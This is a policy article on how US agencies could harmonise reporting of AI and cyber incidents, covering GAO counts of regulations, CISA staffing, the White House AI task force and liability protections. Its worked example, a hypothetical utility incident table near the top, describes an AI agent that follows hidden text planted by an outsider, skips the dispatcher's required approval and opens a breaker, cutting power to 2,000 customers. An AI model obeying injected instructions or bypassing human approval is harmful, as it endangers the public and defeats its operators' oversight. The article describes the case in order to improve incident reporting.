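| Shared case number, with the numbers of related reports | One number for CISA, the FBI and the Energy Department |
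| Who is reporting, and whether firsthand | The utility, firsthand |
| When the event began, was discovered and was contained | Monday at 2:14, 2:20 and 2:45 p.m. |
| The AI system: provider, model, version and agent software | As listed in the utility's records |
| AI's role: target, tool, source, none or unknown | Target |
| Who or what told the AI to act, and any limit it breached | An outsider, through hidden text; it skipped the dispatcher's approval |
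| What happened, with an ATT&CK or ATLAS code if one fits | The agent opened a breaker; prompt injection |
| Effects on information, services and people | 2,000 customers without power for an hour; no known data loss |
| Who else may be at risk | Other utilities that receive the contractor's reports |
| Confidence in each answer, date of last change and limits on sharing | Instruction unknown on Monday, confirmed on Thursday; government and energy companies only |

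Each agency could apply its own definition to this record. Because the instruction came from an outsider, CISA would call the event an AI cybersecurity incident, while NIST would exclude it from its control incidents. The Energy Department would find too few affected customers to meet its outage threshold, although the unauthorized access might matter for its cyber trigger.

The shared case number would be the hardest field to introduce. CISA's form already gives each report an ID, which the sender can use to link a file of malicious code to the report. For an ID to work across agencies, someone would have to issue it and the agencies' computer systems would have to accept it. A shared number could also worry companies, because a regulator might use it to look up details meant only for CISA. The agencies would need to agree on who could see which fields.

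The electricity industry has a small precedent. According to Ampyx Cyber, utilities can already use the Energy Department's form to submit their reports under NERC's standard, so one form can serve two sets of rules even when their thresholds differ.

### How fragmented reporting is

In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, which 22 agencies administered. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July, found 48 regulations that require private companies to report incidents to 27 agencies. GAO and the department used different methods, so the small increase may not mean much. The 48 were among 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Fifteen of them apply to financial services, 11 to transportation and only two to energy.

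No company has to follow all 48, and GAO calls the requirements only "potentially" duplicative. It found the regulations mainly by searching for phrases such as "cyber incident reporting", and it warns that the list may be incomplete and that some classifications were judgment calls. Because GAO searched for cyber rules, its list provides little information about AI failures. For instance, GAO lists the FCC's outage rules as having no requirement to report cybersecurity incidents, although they would cover an outage that an AI tool caused. There are therefore probably more places where an AI incident might have to be reported than GAO's count suggests.

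In July 2026 GAO also brought six people from industry together for a three-hour panel. Energy, financial services and health care had two participants each. Financial services participants described an incident that a company would have to report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed federal rule, and within four business days under Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Each requirement defined a reportable incident differently. Energy participants named eight regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting.

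This evidence is thin, as Ampyx Cyber acknowledges. GAO chose the participants from organizations that had already commented on the rules, and none represented municipal or cooperative utilities. "A few" in its report means one or two people. But an earlier panel of seven representatives, held in September 2025, had a similar complaint. It suggested standard terminology and confidentiality for shared information, according to GAO, and wanted agencies to agree on common definitions of key terms, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

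The department's 2023 report made eight recommendations, including a model definition of a reportable incident and model deadlines and triggers. As of May 2026, the department had not reported any progress on them. A forum of regulators that had informally discussed the problem has been inactive since late 2024. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which is responsible for coordinating the work, did not answer GAO's questions. However, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final federal reporting rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If that is right, the rule could supply the common definition that the 2023 report recommended, but only for cyber incidents.

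### Who coordinates now

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Several industries, including electricity, already have such a center, where members exchange warnings about threats. The AI center would be part of the Department of Homeland Security and would be an obvious place to match reports from AI developers with those from the companies that use their models.

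The planned AI information-sharing center does not seem to exist yet. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date for the center. A memo on the plan was still awaiting a decision, partly because officials wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. No launch appears to have been announced since.

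A newer body has taken over some of the coordination. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said it had set up three subcommittees, including one on incident reporting and response. On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. It adopted no rule and created no new protection, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of the meeting.

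CISA has had no visible part in the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, quotes experts who think the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency that knows them best. Critics see CISA's absence as part of a longer decline. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, writes that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cites an industry source who said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with.

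The administration argues that AI risks involve many agencies and companies, so the government needs one body to coordinate its dealings with them. It can also point out that CISA still has AI responsibilities. The president's June 2026 executive order made CISA, the Treasury Department and NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, insisted the agency was ready for a leading role in carrying out the order, although more than a thousand employees had left. CISA has also kept responding to attacks by AI agents and issuing alerts about them.

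Both sides have a point, because setting policy and handling reports are different jobs. A White House task force is better placed than CISA to make the FBI, the Energy Department and the financial regulators accept a common set of reporting fields. But a utility cannot call the task force in the middle of the night, and CISA runs the form, the sharing process and the playbook. If a subcommittee designs incident reporting without CISA, its definitions may not fit CISA's system. CISA may be contributing in private, but the utility's security staff could not know that.

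The White House is now also trying to get more information through regulators. In early December it sent them a memo urging them to increase voluntary sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Companies may find this request awkward because they have more reason to fear regulators than any other recipient, and the law that bars the use of shared indicators in enforcement was about to expire at the time.

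### Whether wording is the real obstacle

Many practitioners would say that definitions are a secondary problem. Companies share information with people they trust and withhold it when their lawyers see a risk. Compatible report fields also make little difference if CISA has no one free to read the reports.

Experts consulted by GAO named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the 2015 Act lost its long-term authorization, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. His account suggests that established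 sharing relationships can continue despite considerable legal uncertainty.

Common fields would not save enough work to make up for the lost staff. Suppose that CISA received 3,000 reports a year and that inconsistent wording added 20 minutes of analyst work to each. Common fields would then save 1,000 hours a year, about half of one person's working time. The larger benefit would be helping analysts find connections they now miss, such as the three utilities with the same hidden text, but nobody has measured how often analysts miss them.

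For attacks on AI systems, the skeptics are probably right that legal certainty and staffing should come first. Their argument is weaker for malfunctions and uninstructed actions, because legal protection for reporting these depends on how the law defines a cyber threat indicator. That definition was written with attackers in mind, so a company that reports a faulty forecast or an agent that acted without instructions may not be protected. Adding staff at CISA or renewing the same text for ten years would not change that.

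Daniel favors renewing the Act as it stands for a few years, to give Congress time to update it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed, but would add terms such as "distillation attacks", which copy a model by querying it. Renewing the Act first makes sense, since a lapse during drafting would hurt everyone. But Congress should be careful about extending every protection to AI failures. The ban on using reports for enforcement encourages victims of attacks to come forward, but a company could also ignore a known fault, report it to CISA, and then argue that regulators may not use the report. Congress could instead exempt malfunction reports from public disclosure but keep them available to safety regulators.
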